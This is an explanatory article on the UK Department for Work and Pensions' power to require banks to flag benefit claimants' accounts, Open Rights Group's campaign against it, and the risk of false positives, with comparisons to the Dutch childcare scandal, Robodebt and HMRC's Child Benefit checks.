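# Open Rights Group's opposition to bank account checks on UK benefit claimants

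## What is the bank account checking power, and where did it come from?

The Eligibility Verification Measure lets the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most UK benefits, require banks to search their records for accounts that receive certain benefits and report those that match tests DWP has set. A typical test is whether savings exceed the benefit's limit. DWP can require a search without suspecting anyone of anything. Parliament created the scheme in the *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025* (the 2025 Act), and DWP began using it in autumn 2026.

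Open Rights Group (ORG) is a UK organisation that campaigns on privacy, data protection and other digital rights. It opposed an earlier version of the power in 2023 and objected again when a new government revived the idea in 2024. Many other groups did the same, and another privacy organisation, Big Brother Watch, led the coalition.

### The older power and the gap DWP wanted to fill

DWP could obtain bank details long before 2025. Under the Social Security Administration Act 1992, its authorised officers can demand information from a bank about a named person, but only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect benefit fraud. For example, if someone reports that a neighbour on benefits has a large undeclared savings account, an investigator who finds the report credible can ask the bank about that neighbour.

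DWP complained that it had few leads on certain kinds of wrong payment. Its *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026), the official guide to the new scheme, explains that the department can already check a claimant's wages against tax records but has no comparable, timely source for savings or time spent abroad. A claimant who understates their savings, deliberately or by mistake, may therefore go unnoticed for years while a debt builds up. DWP estimates that benefit overpayments of all kinds came to £9.5 billion in 2024 to 2025.

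Under the new power, DWP specifies a benefit and a test, and the bank finds the people who match. GB News, in *DWP to check bank accounts of millions in major benefits crackdown*, reported that DWP described this as a major change from rules that allow access to financial records only on reasonable grounds for suspicion. The 2025 Act forbids DWP to give the bank any personal data, so officials cannot use the new power to ask about a named claimant. They still need the suspicion-based route for that.

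### From a late amendment to an Act

The Conservative government first proposed the power in November 2023, as a late amendment to the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (the DPDI Bill). The Bill had reached report stage in the House of Commons, so the committee of MPs that examines a bill line by line had already finished its work. The power was clause 128 and Schedule 11 in the version sent to the House of Lords. The DPDI Bill never became law because it fell in 2024, when Parliament closed for the general election.

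Labour won that election and announced in September 2024 that it would legislate for bank checks of its own. The new Bill reached the Commons on 22 January 2025. Its clause numbers changed as it went through Parliament, so briefings from different months may cite different ones. DWP's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) list the measure as clause 74 and Schedule 3 in the Lords print of April 2025, but it is section 78 and Schedule 3 in the finished Act. The 2025 Act puts the working rules in a new Schedule 3B to the 1992 Act. The Bill became law on 2 December 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025* (2025).

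Under DWP's *The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1)* (2025), the measure came into force at the start of February 2026, two months after the Act passed, but DWP still needed a code of practice before it could send a bank anything. DWP opened a consultation on draft codes on 8 December 2025. The final codes came out on 14 May 2026, when the minister responsible, Andrew Western, told Parliament that the consultation responses had strengthened them (*Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025*, 2026).

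Labour's version is narrower than the one that fell in 2024 and adds a form of outside scrutiny.

| | DPDI Bill, 2023 | 2025 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits covered | A wide range of benefits | Universal Credit, Pension Credit, and Employment and Support Allowance; ministers can add others only if both Houses of Parliament approve |
| State Pension | Within the power | Excluded by the Act itself |
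| Data limits | DWP's notice would specify the account information required | Minimum details of matching accounts and their holders; express bans on transaction information and on sensitive categories of personal data |
| Oversight | No independent reviewer | An independent reviewer, whose yearly report goes before Parliament |

Pensioners who receive Pension Credit, the top-up for those on low incomes, come within the scheme even though the State Pension is excluded.

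### What happens when DWP sends a notice

Denise, an invented claimant, receives Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low incomes. She has £2,000 in the current account where her benefit is paid and £15,000 in a savings account at the same bank. Savings between £6,000 and £16,000 reduce a Universal Credit award, and a claimant with more than £16,000 normally gets nothing. Denise's total of £17,000 appears to put her £1,000 over the limit.

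DWP begins the process by sending the bank a legal demand called an Eligibility Verification Notice. It can send one to any firm that is authorised to accept deposits or issue electronic money and offers accounts into which a covered benefit may be paid, including app-based providers as well as high-street banks. Before sending the notice, DWP must record why it considers it necessary and proportionate, get a senior civil servant's approval and offer to discuss with the bank what compliance will involve. A notice can require a single search or repeated searches over up to a year.

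The notice contains one or more eligibility indicators, which are criteria that suggest a payment may be wrong. For Universal Credit, DWP gives the example of having more than £16,000 in savings. DWP could set a higher figure to catch only larger discrepancies, or a lower one to check people whose savings should reduce their award without ending it. Another kind of indicator is time abroad, and the consumer organisation Which? gives the example of a Pension Credit claimant who appears to have been out of the country for more than four weeks. The full list is secret. Each bank runs its own search. Ruby Sullivan points out in *Benefits and banks* (2026), a Child Poverty Action Group guide for welfare advisers, that it is unclear how much room banks have to interpret an indicator, so a claimant's chance of being reported to DWP may depend partly on where they bank.

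Denise's bank now looks for accounts that receive Universal Credit, and finds her current account. It then adds any other accounts she holds there, known as linked accounts. Personal current, savings and investment accounts count, as do some children's accounts that the holder keeps in trust. Credit cards, current account mortgages, business accounts and accounts outside the UK are excluded. The bank may test the accounts together, which catches Denise even though neither of her accounts exceeds £16,000 alone. If she had kept the £15,000 at a different bank, neither bank would have seen a total above the limit, because each searches only its own records.

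The checks can also cover people who share an account with a claimant. If Denise's Universal Credit went into an account she shared with her partner, the bank could not tell which of them was the claimant, so it would treat both people's accounts as in scope. If the benefit went into her sole account and she also shared a savings account with her brother, the bank could report the shared account but not her brother's other accounts. Some of the people a bank reports will not be claimants, because the money may go into the account of an appointee, who manages someone else's claim, or a private landlord whom DWP pays directly.

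Because Denise's accounts match, the bank sends DWP a report, or flag. It can contain:

- her name and date of birth;
- the sort codes and account numbers;
- an indication of how the accounts met the test, such as the fact that the total exceeded £16,000;
- the date on which the accounts most recently began to meet it.

The bank may not send statements, transaction information or special category data, the legal term for sensitive details such as ethnicity or political opinions. It can, however, confirm that a person receives the benefit in question, even where that reveals something about their health. The information must be no more than a year old, except for the date when the match began. The bank sends nothing about customers whose accounts do not match, although it has to search those accounts to check.

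Sullivan explains that the ban on transaction information covers anything that could identify a payment's amount, its subject or the other party. She presumes that a bank could still report the country where a customer had used an account. DWP's own example of an overseas indicator, the dates of consecutive use abroad, seems to depend on that.

A bank that ignores a notice without a reasonable excuse faces a fixed penalty of up to £1,000 and then up to £40 a day, a rate DWP can ask a tribunal to raise. DWP can also penalise a bank for sending inaccurate or prohibited data. The bank has 14 days to ask DWP for a review, and it can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal if it is the wrong recipient, the notice breaks the rules in Schedule 3B or compliance would be unduly onerous. Denise has no part in this process, and nobody will have told her about the notice. She can complain to DWP or to the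 data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, and she can contest whatever DWP later decides about her benefit.

### What DWP does with a flag

DWP first compares the bank's report with its own records to check whether the account holder is a claimant. If the report is about a landlord or an appointee with no relevant claim, DWP must keep it from the teams that handle benefits and destroy it once it is no longer needed.

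Denise is a claimant, so an official looks at what DWP already knows about her. She may have declared the money long ago, and it may have come from a compensation payment that the benefit rules disregard. In that case her award is correct, DWP may take no further action, and she may never learn that her bank reported her. If she declared savings of £4,000, DWP will probably contact her about the discrepancy. It aims to act promptly, "for example within one month", and commits to telling the people it contacts what information prompted it to do so.

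By law, DWP cannot suspend a payment, change an award or use its investigative powers on the basis of a flag alone. It must first consider the other relevant information it holds, and it has committed to having a member of staff make the decision. If the full £17,000 counts, Denise loses her entitlement for as long as she stays above the limit. DWP may then re-examine other benefits she receives. If officials come to suspect that she lied, they can use the older power, which requires suspicion, to ask her bank for much more information. The flag may form part of the grounds for that suspicion.

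A claimant normally has one month from an adverse decision to ask for a mandatory reconsideration, DWP's internal review, and can appeal after that. DWP also says it will correct any underpayment its enquiries reveal.

Financial firms commit an offence if they fail to report suspected money laundering, so banks searching for unexpected savings might seem obliged to report every match. The 2025 Act removes liability for not reporting where the information comes solely from complying with a notice, and DWP tells banks in its code not to treat a match as evidence of wrongdoing.

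### Where things stood in late 2026

IBTimes UK's *DWP Bank Account Checks Could Reach Pensioners' and Claimants' Linked Accounts* (2026) gives 26 October 2026 as the date of the first notice. DWP has confirmed that it has issued a notice, but not when. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records that on 2 November the minister Lilian Greenwood declined to tell an MP the date, the bank or the benefits involved. She said these details could help people evade the checks and might harm the commercial interests of the "small number" of institutions taking part.

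The scheme is in what DWP calls a test-and-learn phase, in which it plans to refine the indicators, flag fewer people it is paying correctly, test data transfers and work out how many staff it needs to follow up what the banks send. DWP may be lenient with banks over deadlines, but it will use the information from the first notices to correct claimants' real awards. It expects eventually to reach nearly everyone who receives the three benefits, and the projected savings depend on this wider scheme. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records those savings as £1.2 billion over five years, in another question from the same MP.

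Headlines on 9 November then made it seem that the power had been scrapped. David Lynch (2026), in *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped*, wrote for the Press Association that the Chancellor, John Healey, had reportedly abandoned a plan to let DWP officials see the savings of people applying for Universal Credit.

The abandoned measure was very probably a separate proposal. An Eligibility Verification Notice finds people through the account that receives their DWP benefit, and someone who is still applying has no such account. The description fits an item in the *Spring Statement 2025* (2025), in which the Treasury costed extra checks on "potential Universal Credit claimants" and their savings, expected to yield about £200 million a year by the end of the decade. David Jeffery's *Labour still has an addiction to welfare spending* (2026) attributes the abandoned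 measure to Healey's predecessor, Rachel Reeves, who delivered that statement. The link is an inference from the descriptions, and the two schemes have been easy to confuse from the start. In March 2025, Civil Service World's coverage of the *Spring Statement* attached the £200 million figure to bank checks under the 2025 Bill and went on to describe the Eligibility Verification Measure.

On the same day as the headlines, Greenwood set out DWP's position more clearly in a further answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). Greenwood listed the three benefits the measure applies to and said it was in a test-and-learn phase "before the measure is scaled further".

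## What did Open Rights Group object to, and what did it do?

ORG made most of its case against bank checks in two short texts from late 2023, when the power was still part of the DPDI Bill. Open Rights Group's *DPDI Bill* is a press release from 28 November, the day before MPs debated the amendment, and it quotes Mariano delli Santi, then ORG's policy manager. Two weeks later, Alexander Dolphin (2023) expanded the argument in *Government powers overdrawn*, a blog post for ORG. Both texts concern a broader power than the one Parliament eventually passed, so some of their objections no longer apply and others are weaker.

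### ORG's objections to the 2023 power

ORG's main practical worry was that officials would misread bank data and wrongly stop people's benefits. The press release does not explain how this would happen, but a bank balance alone does not show whether the benefit rules disregard some of the money, as they might in Denise's case. Delli Santi said the risk was not just hypothetical and cited the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly accused more than 20,000 families of child benefit fraud.

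Two years later ORG described a British case of officials misreading data in a different scheme. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority that pays Child Benefit, had compared recipients with Home Office travel records to find families who had left the country. In evidence to the Commons Public Accounts Committee in December 2025, ORG explained that some parents had booked flights they never boarded, and others had come home through Dublin, a route on which Home Office data can miss a return. HMRC suspended roughly 24,000 payments before pausing to review them. An earlier trial had reportedly produced wrong results in 46% of cases, yet HMRC later dropped a cross-check against payroll tax records. Journalists told ORG that at least 63% of the cases had turned out to be wrong, and that only 4% had so far proved to be incorrect claims.

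The HMRC case supports ORG's point about misreading, but it is less useful for predicting what happens after a DWP flag. HMRC stopped payments based on a data match, which the 2025 Act forbids DWP to do. ORG does not seem to have secured that restriction. Big Brother Watch's *What do the Government's bank spying powers mean for me?* (2025) describes it as a concession won by Big Brother Watch's own campaign.

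ORG also warned that the checks could single out migrants and refugees. Many of them legally send money to relatives abroad, and ORG feared that a test for overseas transfers would bring them under unwarranted suspicion. The 2025 Act's ban on transaction information removes much of this risk, but time spent abroad is still a possible indicator. People with family overseas are more likely to make long trips, so this test may affect them more than others, although some of the flags will be correct.

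ORG argued that fear of constant monitoring might stop eligible migrants and refugees from claiming benefits, leaving some of them in poverty or homeless. It did not estimate how many. The effect would be hard to measure, since people who never claim do not appear in DWP's records and the number of claims changes for many other reasons. The later safeguards may not help much, because people who fear the checks may not know about the limits on them and cannot look up the secret indicators.

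ORG also objected to how the state regards claimants. It said the policy treated vulnerable groups "as potential criminals rather than individuals in need of support", and delli Santi said it would add to the stigma they already face. Dolphin invoked the social contract, arguing that people pay National Insurance on the understanding that the state will support them when they need it, and that they should not lose rights when they do. DWP's instruction to banks not to treat a match as evidence of wrongdoing may protect customers after they are flagged, but it does not address the objection to searches without suspicion. Big Brother Watch still says the finished Act treats claimants as "suspects-by-default".

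ORG sometimes overstated what DWP would be able to do. The press release says the department could "gain access to UK residents' bank accounts arbitrarily", but it also explains that banks would hand over information. DWP officials could not have looked through accounts themselves. The word "arbitrarily" is easier to defend, because DWP would not have needed to suspect anyone.

Dolphin also objected to how many people the 2023 power would cover, citing the MP Stephen Timms, who had told Parliament that it would reach the 12.6 million people who receive the State Pension. Morning Star's *Government smuggles welfare surveillance powers into data protection Bill, campaigners warn* gave the same figure when it covered ORG's warning. The 2025 Act meets this objection by excluding the State Pension. Big Brother Watch (2025) told MPs that about 9.4 million people receive the three benefits the Act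 does cover. Some of them are pensioners on Pension Credit, which fits Dolphin's point that older people would be covered in several ways.

ORG complained that the government had added hundreds of amendments so late that MPs could barely examine them. Delli Santi wanted more time for the whole Bill, partly because of a separate risk to the UK's adequacy decision, the European Commission ruling that lets personal data flow freely between the EU and the UK. Delli Santi said losing it would cost British businesses £1.2 billion in legal fees alone.

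Labour largely answered the complaint about time. The 2023 amendment had missed the committee stage altogether, but Labour's Bill had a full one in the Commons. Hansard's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill (Fifth sitting) Debate* (2025) shows MPs working through the Bill clause by clause on 4 March 2025. The committee also heard from critics, including Rick Burgess of the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People. Big Brother Watch's *Briefing on the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill* (2025) quotes him telling MPs that a trawl of this kind means "simply looking at everyone". Big Brother Watch still thought the process was rushed, because MPs had only seven working days between the introduction of the 116-page Bill and their first debate on it.

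### Why ORG thought the combination was worse than its parts

Dolphin's most distinctive argument was about how the bank power would interact with two other changes in the DPDI Bill. Together, the three measures would have:

- given DWP more financial data about claimants while it was expanding its use of AI to look for fraud;
- weakened the limits on solely automated decisions, which are decisions about a person taken with no meaningful human involvement, except where they used special category data;
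- made it easier for organisations to refuse when people asked to see the data held about them.

The law already let organisations refuse requests that were manifestly unfounded or excessive. The DPDI Bill would have lowered that threshold to "vexatious" or "excessive". Dolphin said organisations could also have refused to correct or erase data if they lacked the resources.

These changes reinforce one another because human review and access to data both help catch mistakes. Suppose part of Denise's £17,000 is compensation that the rules disregard, so DWP is paying her correctly. If the bank power is the only change, an official can check her file and find the compensation. If DWP can also automate the decision, software might cut her payment before anyone checks. She can still challenge the decision, but to do that well she needs to know what data the software used, and DWP now has more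 grounds for refusing to tell her. Dolphin added that a right of appeal does little for people who lack the access, money or technical knowledge to examine how a system works.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the bank power leads to 1,000 mistaken flags, human review catches 90% of them, and half of the people still affected get the mistake corrected after seeing their data. That leaves 50 people with a wrong decision. The number rises to 100 if people lose access to their data, 500 if they lose only human review, and 1,000 if they lose both. Removing both safeguards therefore adds 950 wrong decisions, nearly twice the 500 you would get by adding up the separate effects of removing each one.

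The argument depends on DWP letting software make the decisions. The DPDI Bill would have made that easier, but Dolphin cited no plan to stop benefits automatically because of bank data. The post's evidence was that DWP already used algorithms to look for fraud and disclosed little about how they worked. An algorithm that chooses whom to investigate can still cause harm, but an official has a chance to catch a mistake before anyone's payment changes.

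Three months after Dolphin's post, Selman and Leslie (2024) listed the same three changes in *House of Lords must act now to stop data bill weakening rights*, written for the Public Law Project, a legal charity. They warned that the Bill would make it harder for people to know how organisations were using their data or making decisions about them.

Labour later split up the package, putting the bank power in the 2025 Act and the looser rules on automated decisions in a separate Data (Use and Access) Bill. In *Briefing*, delli Santi (2025) welcomed Labour's removal of the "vexatious" test but objected to a new clause requiring organisations to make only a "reasonable search" for a person's data. Delli Santi argued that this would reward bad record-keeping, because an organisation whose files were hard to search could do less. Part of the 2023 combination therefore survived, although DWP's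 commitment to human decisions limits its effect on bank flags.

### How ORG campaigned

ORG opposed the bank power as part of a broader campaign on data protection. The campaign's main page, *Hands Off Our Data*, also covers police records, smart meters and the use of personal data to train AI. While the DPDI Bill was before Parliament, ORG ran an online action page against it, where it warned that the government would be able to "snoop on the bank accounts" of anyone who claimed any benefit.

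Labour announced its own version of the power in September 2024. ORG's director, Jim Killock, then signed a joint letter, dated 30 September, asking the Work and Pensions Secretary, Liz Kendall, to abandon it. Big Brother Watch led the effort and more than a dozen other organisations joined, according to its *Campaigners write to Secretary of State DWP to stop bank spying* (2024). The signatories compared the likely result to the Horizon scandal, in which a faulty Post Office computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. Killock's signature is the clearest evidence that ORG opposed Labour's plan as well as the Conservative one. However, the government introduced its Bill almost four months after the letter, which therefore could not take account of the Bill's safeguards.

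ORG then concentrated on the Data (Use and Access) Bill. On the day the government published the Bill, ORG issued *Data Use and Access Bill will fail to protect public*, which quotes delli Santi's warning that life-changing decisions about welfare, policing and immigration "could be made without human review". On 6 December 2024, ORG followed with an open letter to Peter Kyle, the technology secretary. ORG's *ADM joint letter* (2024) lists 19 organisations and more than 30 individuals, many of them academics, as signatories. Statewatch's *UK* credits ORG with coordinating the letter.

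The signatories asked Kyle to reconsider the clauses on automated decisions. One of their examples was the 2020 A-level results, when an algorithm assigned students' grades. They said people could challenge a decision like that under the existing law but not under the new one. The letter does not mention bank checks. ORG publicised the letter in a press release, Open Rights Group's *Letter to Peter Kyle*, which also invited readers to sign a petition and write to their MPs.

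Delli Santi connected the two subjects in only one sentence of the February 2025 briefing for MPs debating the Data (Use and Access) Bill. That sentence says protection against automated decisions was becoming more important partly because DWP was getting new powers to obtain bank data. The briefing urged MPs to delete clause 80, which loosened the limits on solely automated decisions, and to extend the existing protection to partly automated ones.

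That extension could have mattered a good deal for bank checks. An official decides what happens to Denise's benefit, so a rule limited to solely automated decisions may not help her. The Information Commissioner's Office had recommended a similar extension in 2021.

Ministers replied that people could still opt out of automated decisions by using a general right to object to how an organisation uses their data. Delli Santi answered that an organisation can override such an objection by citing its own interests, which leaves the individual to prove that theirs matter more. The briefing acknowledges that the existing protection also had exceptions. It did not apply if a person had consented, a contract required the automated decision, or Parliament had authorised it with suitable safeguards. Parliament later loosened the limits through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

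### ORG's part in the fight over the 2025 Bill

ORG does not appear to have published a briefing, evidence or any other detailed response to the 2025 Bill. In its February 2025 evidence, Big Brother Watch listed the organisations that backed removing the bank power, and ORG was not among them. Big Brother Watch gave similar lists in October for several House of Lords amendments, including one that would have required DWP to tell people about flags on their accounts. Privacy International, Age UK and the Public Law Project all appear in these lists, but ORG does not. The lists show only who endorsed particular amendments, so ORG's absence does not mean it had changed its mind.

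It is less clear whether ORG signed another joint letter that month, to Kendall's successor, Pat McFadden. *Charities warn vulnerable people at risk from government bank spying powers* (2025) says that its publisher, Big Brother Watch, signed with ten other groups, but does not list them all. The Independent's *Labour bank spying bill will bring 'unprecedented surveillance,' charities warn* names three of the ten: Age UK, Citizens Advice South Warwickshire and Disability Rights UK.

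ORG's own material suggests that it was focused on other issues. In June 2026 its campaign page still linked to Dolphin's 2023 post but had nothing on the 2025 Act. Its evidence on the HMRC case, from the month the Act became law, discusses data checks for welfare fraud but does not mention the bank power. In that evidence, ORG described welfare fraud detection as important and argued that the public would stop supporting such work if the Information Commissioner's Office did not enforce data protection law. Its opposition to bank checks was therefore not opposition to all use of data against fraud.

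Big Brother Watch did far more work on the bank power than Open Rights Group did. It commissioned legal advice on the 2023 version and wrote to Mel Stride, then Work and Pensions Secretary, with the campaign group Organise and more than 40 other organisations. Big Brother Watch's *270,000 people sign petitions urging Government to "stop bank spying"* indicates the scale of the public response by May 2024. In 2025 the group gave evidence to the Commons committee and recommended amendments that parliamentarians tabled. Its claim to have "defeated" the Conservative version overstates its role, since the election ended the DPDI Bill. Other groups also worked on the detail of the 2025 Bill. JUSTICE's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill 2025* records that JUSTICE, a law reform charity, gave MPs written and oral evidence and briefed the Lords throughout.

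ORG took the lead on automated decisions. Killock signed Big Brother Watch's letter in September 2024, and Big Brother Watch signed the letter ORG coordinated that December. There is no evidence that the two organisations formally agreed to divide the work this way.

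## Would automated flags lead to innocent claimants being investigated?

Some innocent claimants will almost certainly face questions because of the bank checks. DWP itself expects mistakes, since one purpose of its test-and-learn phase is to "minimise false positives", which are flags on the accounts of people it is paying correctly. The harm they cause depends on how common they are and on what officials do before acting on one.

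### Fixed rules and risk scores

An automated check can flag claims using a fixed rule, such as whether the claimant has more than £16,000, or a statistical risk score. The score measures how closely a claim matches patterns found in past cases of fraud or error.

Under the final code of practice, DWP gives banks fixed rules and does not ask them to predict who is likely to be dishonest. The code defines eligibility indicators as specific criteria based on each benefit's eligibility rules, and its two examples, savings and time abroad, fit that definition.

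A fixed rule can still flag someone wrongly, because the benefit rules count a claimant's capital, which can differ from their bank balance. Suppose £5,000 of the £17,000 in Denise's account belongs to her mother, and Denise holds it in trust to pay for her mother's care. Denise's capital is £12,000, which is below the limit, but her bank only knows that the account holds £17,000.

Timing can cause the same problem. Sullivan explains that earnings and benefits count as capital only after the period they were paid for. Someone with £15,500 in savings who has just received £1,200 in wages would have £16,700 in the bank and match the test, even though their capital was still £15,500. Sullivan is concerned that the code mentions disregards but not these other two exceptions.

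A test for time abroad is less direct. The dates of an account's use abroad show when someone used it there, but that person may not have been the claimant. One partner might take a joint account's card on a long trip while the other stays at home. The rules also allow some longer absences, such as for medical treatment.

Risk scores can also reproduce the habits of past investigators. If 2% of claimants in each of two groups of 10,000 committed fraud, investigators who checked 1,000 people in the first group and 2,000 in the second would expect to find 20 frauds in the first and 40 in the second. Software trained on those totals could rate the second group as twice as risky, although fraud is equally common in both. Investigators would then check the second group even more.

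ORG's worries about biased AI do not apply directly to the banks' searches as DWP describes them, because a savings rule is not trained on past cases. It can still affect some groups more than others, for example if disabled people are more likely to hold compensation that benefit rules disregard.

Bias could also enter after a flag reaches DWP. The code requires staff to decide whether to make further enquiries, but it does not address whether software may rank the flags for them. If DWP ranked them by risk score, claimants in some groups could face more questions than others with the same bank balance.

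UK Parliament's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill*, as it stood after the Lords' report stage, defines an indicator more loosely than the code does. An indicator need only be a criterion suggesting that a benefit may be "incorrectly paid". A statistical pattern might meet that test, so only the code seems to limit indicators to eligibility rules.

### How many flags would be right?

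Even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false positives if the problem it is meant to detect is rare. As an invented example, suppose banks check 1,000,000 accounts and DWP is paying 3% of the holders wrongly. If the check detects 90% of those 30,000 cases, it produces 27,000 correct flags. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 970,000 accounts, it produces 48,500 false positives, so only about 36% of all the flags are correct.

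If DWP is paying just 0.5% of claims wrongly, the same check produces 4,500 correct flags and 49,750 false positives, so only 8% of flags are correct. The table also includes a more precise check, which wrongly flags 1% of correct claims. All the figures are invented.

| Claims paid wrongly | Correct claims flagged | Correct flags | False positives | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
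| 3% | 5% | 27,000 | 48,500 | 36% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 4,500 | 49,750 | 8% |
| 3% | 1% | 27,000 | 9,700 | 74% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |

The relevant error rate is the one for the problem a bank is testing for. If it tests for savings, overpayments caused by undeclared earnings do not make its flags more reliable.

The real scheme may wrongly flag far fewer than 5% of correct claims. The £16,000 test would flag a correctly paid Universal Credit claimant only if their accounts at one bank held more than that, and few people on a means-tested benefit have so much money. DWP could reduce wrongful flags further by raising the threshold. A £20,000 threshold would no longer flag the worker with £15,500 in savings on payday. However, it would still flag someone with £50,000 of disregarded compensation, and it would miss Denise even if all of her £17,000 counted.

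A false positive does not always lead to an investigation. If officials could clear 60% of the 48,500 false positives by checking DWP's own records, 19,400 correctly paid people would still face questions. These would tend to be people whose records did not explain the money in their accounts. DWP acknowledges in its code that a claimant may not have told it about a compensation payment that the rules disregard.

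Some correctly flagged claimants are still innocent of fraud, because they were overpaid through an honest mistake. In a Commons debate transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill*, Andrew Western argued that the checks would help these claimants by catching mistakes before they built up large debts. DWP can recover Universal Credit overpayments even when the claimant made an honest mistake, so catching them early is a real benefit to those claimants, but not to people DWP was already paying correctly.

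### DWP's earlier algorithms

DWP has used an algorithm to score the risk of error in claims for Housing Benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay rent. Local councils, which run the benefit, reviewed the claims it flagged as likely to be wrong. In June 2024 the Guardian reported figures that Big Brother Watch had obtained under freedom of information law. About two-thirds of the claims flagged over three years were legitimate, so some 200,000 people had faced unnecessary reviews.

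So about one flag in three was right. That may be much better than choosing claims at random, depending on how common errors were among all claims. But DWP was willing to keep using a tool when most of the people it flagged had done nothing wrong.

Another DWP model checks for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment. It uses machine learning to find patterns in past cases and refers suspicious requests to staff. The Public Law Project obtained an internal fairness analysis from February 2024, which found statistically significant differences in outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The analysis did not cover race, sex or religion. DWP defended the system partly by saying that a person always made the final decision.

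These differences are concerning, but they do not prove unlawful discrimination. Fraud rates may differ between groups, or the model may have learned from uneven past checks. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, published findings on the model in 2025 with a caveat about small samples. When a group has few cases, an apparent difference may be due to chance, and a real one may go unnoticed.

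The two tools are better evidence of DWP's conduct than of how accurate bank flags are likely to be, because a balance above £16,000 is stronger evidence of a wrong payment than a resemblance to past cases. But DWP has given much the same assurance that staff will review bank flags as it gave about the advances model, where staff review did not prevent unequal referrals.

### Are the Dutch and Australian scandals fair comparisons?

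ORG compared the checks to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. Officials had reclaimed families' entire childcare benefit over small administrative mistakes, which left some parents with debts of tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch data protection regulator separately found that the tax authority had unlawfully used nationality in a risk-scoring system.

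The UK scheme lacks the most distinctive of these causes. DWP's published examples of indicators do not include nationality, and its rules do not generally require claimants to repay everything because of a missing document. The £16,000 limit is a partial parallel, however. Someone £1 over it normally loses their whole Universal Credit award, so a small mistake about savings can lead to a large debt.

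Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, officials estimated people's fortnightly earnings by spreading their annual income from tax records evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and nothing while claiming benefits for the other half, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they were entitled to full support. The government then expected people to disprove the resulting debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

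A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was unfair and illegal, and that officials had continued it despite legal warnings. The government had claimed about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people.

DWP will not calculate debts from averages. A bank's report that a balance passed a threshold is usually accurate, and DWP must then work out whether the money counts. The more worrying similarity is the burden on claimants. Denise may have to prove that £5,000 belongs to her mother if nothing in her file shows it.

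The closest comparison is HMRC's use of travel records to stop Child Benefit payments. Big Brother Watch and JUSTICE (2025) cited the case in their briefing on the final Lords amendments to the 2025 Bill.

Newer figures on those checks are less damning than the ones journalists gave ORG. According to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, HMRC wrongly suspended payments to about 13,700 of roughly 23,800 families. About 9,600 were ineligible, so about 40% of the flags were right. The other 500 cases were unresolved.

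The scheme still made financial sense for the government. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC estimated a return of £14 for every £1 spent, while the government usually expects at least £3 from such work. HMRC estimated savings of £60 million, less than half of what it had first assumed for the year, and its staff had to handle more than 22,500 calls from claimants. A check can save far more than it costs even if most of the people it flags are innocent, so DWP's projected savings are a poor guide to how many innocent people it will question.

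Gareth Davies, head of the National Audit Office, concluded in *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* that HMRC had failed to balance catching fraud against the effects on claimants, but he did not think this should discourage it from trying new methods. Much of the harm came from HMRC stopping payments before checking whether the travel data was right, so the harm from bank account checks would depend largely on what DWP must do before it acts on a flag.

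### Does a person have to review each flag?

On fears about innocent claimants, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)'s *Government response to the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act* (2026) says that banks share the information without any presumption of wrongdoing and that a flag will not trigger an automatic suspension. It adds that a trained member of staff will make any decision that changes someone's entitlement, and that if DWP needs to clarify something, it will give the claimant a chance to respond before it decides.

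These safeguards are substantial, but they do not all have the same legal force. Peers had tried to put human review into the Act itself. Under their version of the Bill, an indicator alone was not reasonable grounds for suspicion, and a person "with appropriate seniority and experience" had to review the bank's information before DWP could change or suspend a benefit or use its investigative powers.

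The government replaced that wording with a duty to consider other relevant information first. Western told MPs that it was unclear who would count as senior enough, and that the amendment might limit the weight DWP could give to bank information. A Conservative spokesperson welcomed the replacement as an explicit requirement for review by a "suitably qualified human officer", but the government had declined to accept that requirement.

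The new duty also does not require DWP's own files to support the flag. Western said that a bank's response could be "sufficient for us to launch a fraud investigation" once officials had considered everything else. Lord Vaux, who had proposed the original amendment, asked whether bank information could ever be the only basis for a decision. According to Westminster Brief's transcript of the Lords debate, *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill* (2025), the minister, Baroness Sherlock, replied that DWP "will always hold some other information", such as what a claimant has declared about their savings. That is reassuring if the file explains the money, but if Denise never mentioned the £5,000 she holds for her mother, her declaration may make the flag look more suspicious.

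DWP promises in the code that "a human will make any final decisions that affect benefit entitlement". It cannot change the code substantially without consulting the public and putting a new version before Parliament. Breaking the code does not in itself make anyone liable in court, but a court can take the breach into account.

Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions on the minister's behalf if an official is responsible for operating it. A duty on the minister to consider other information may therefore not guarantee that a person considers it. However, the law gives the decision to use investigative powers to an authorised officer.

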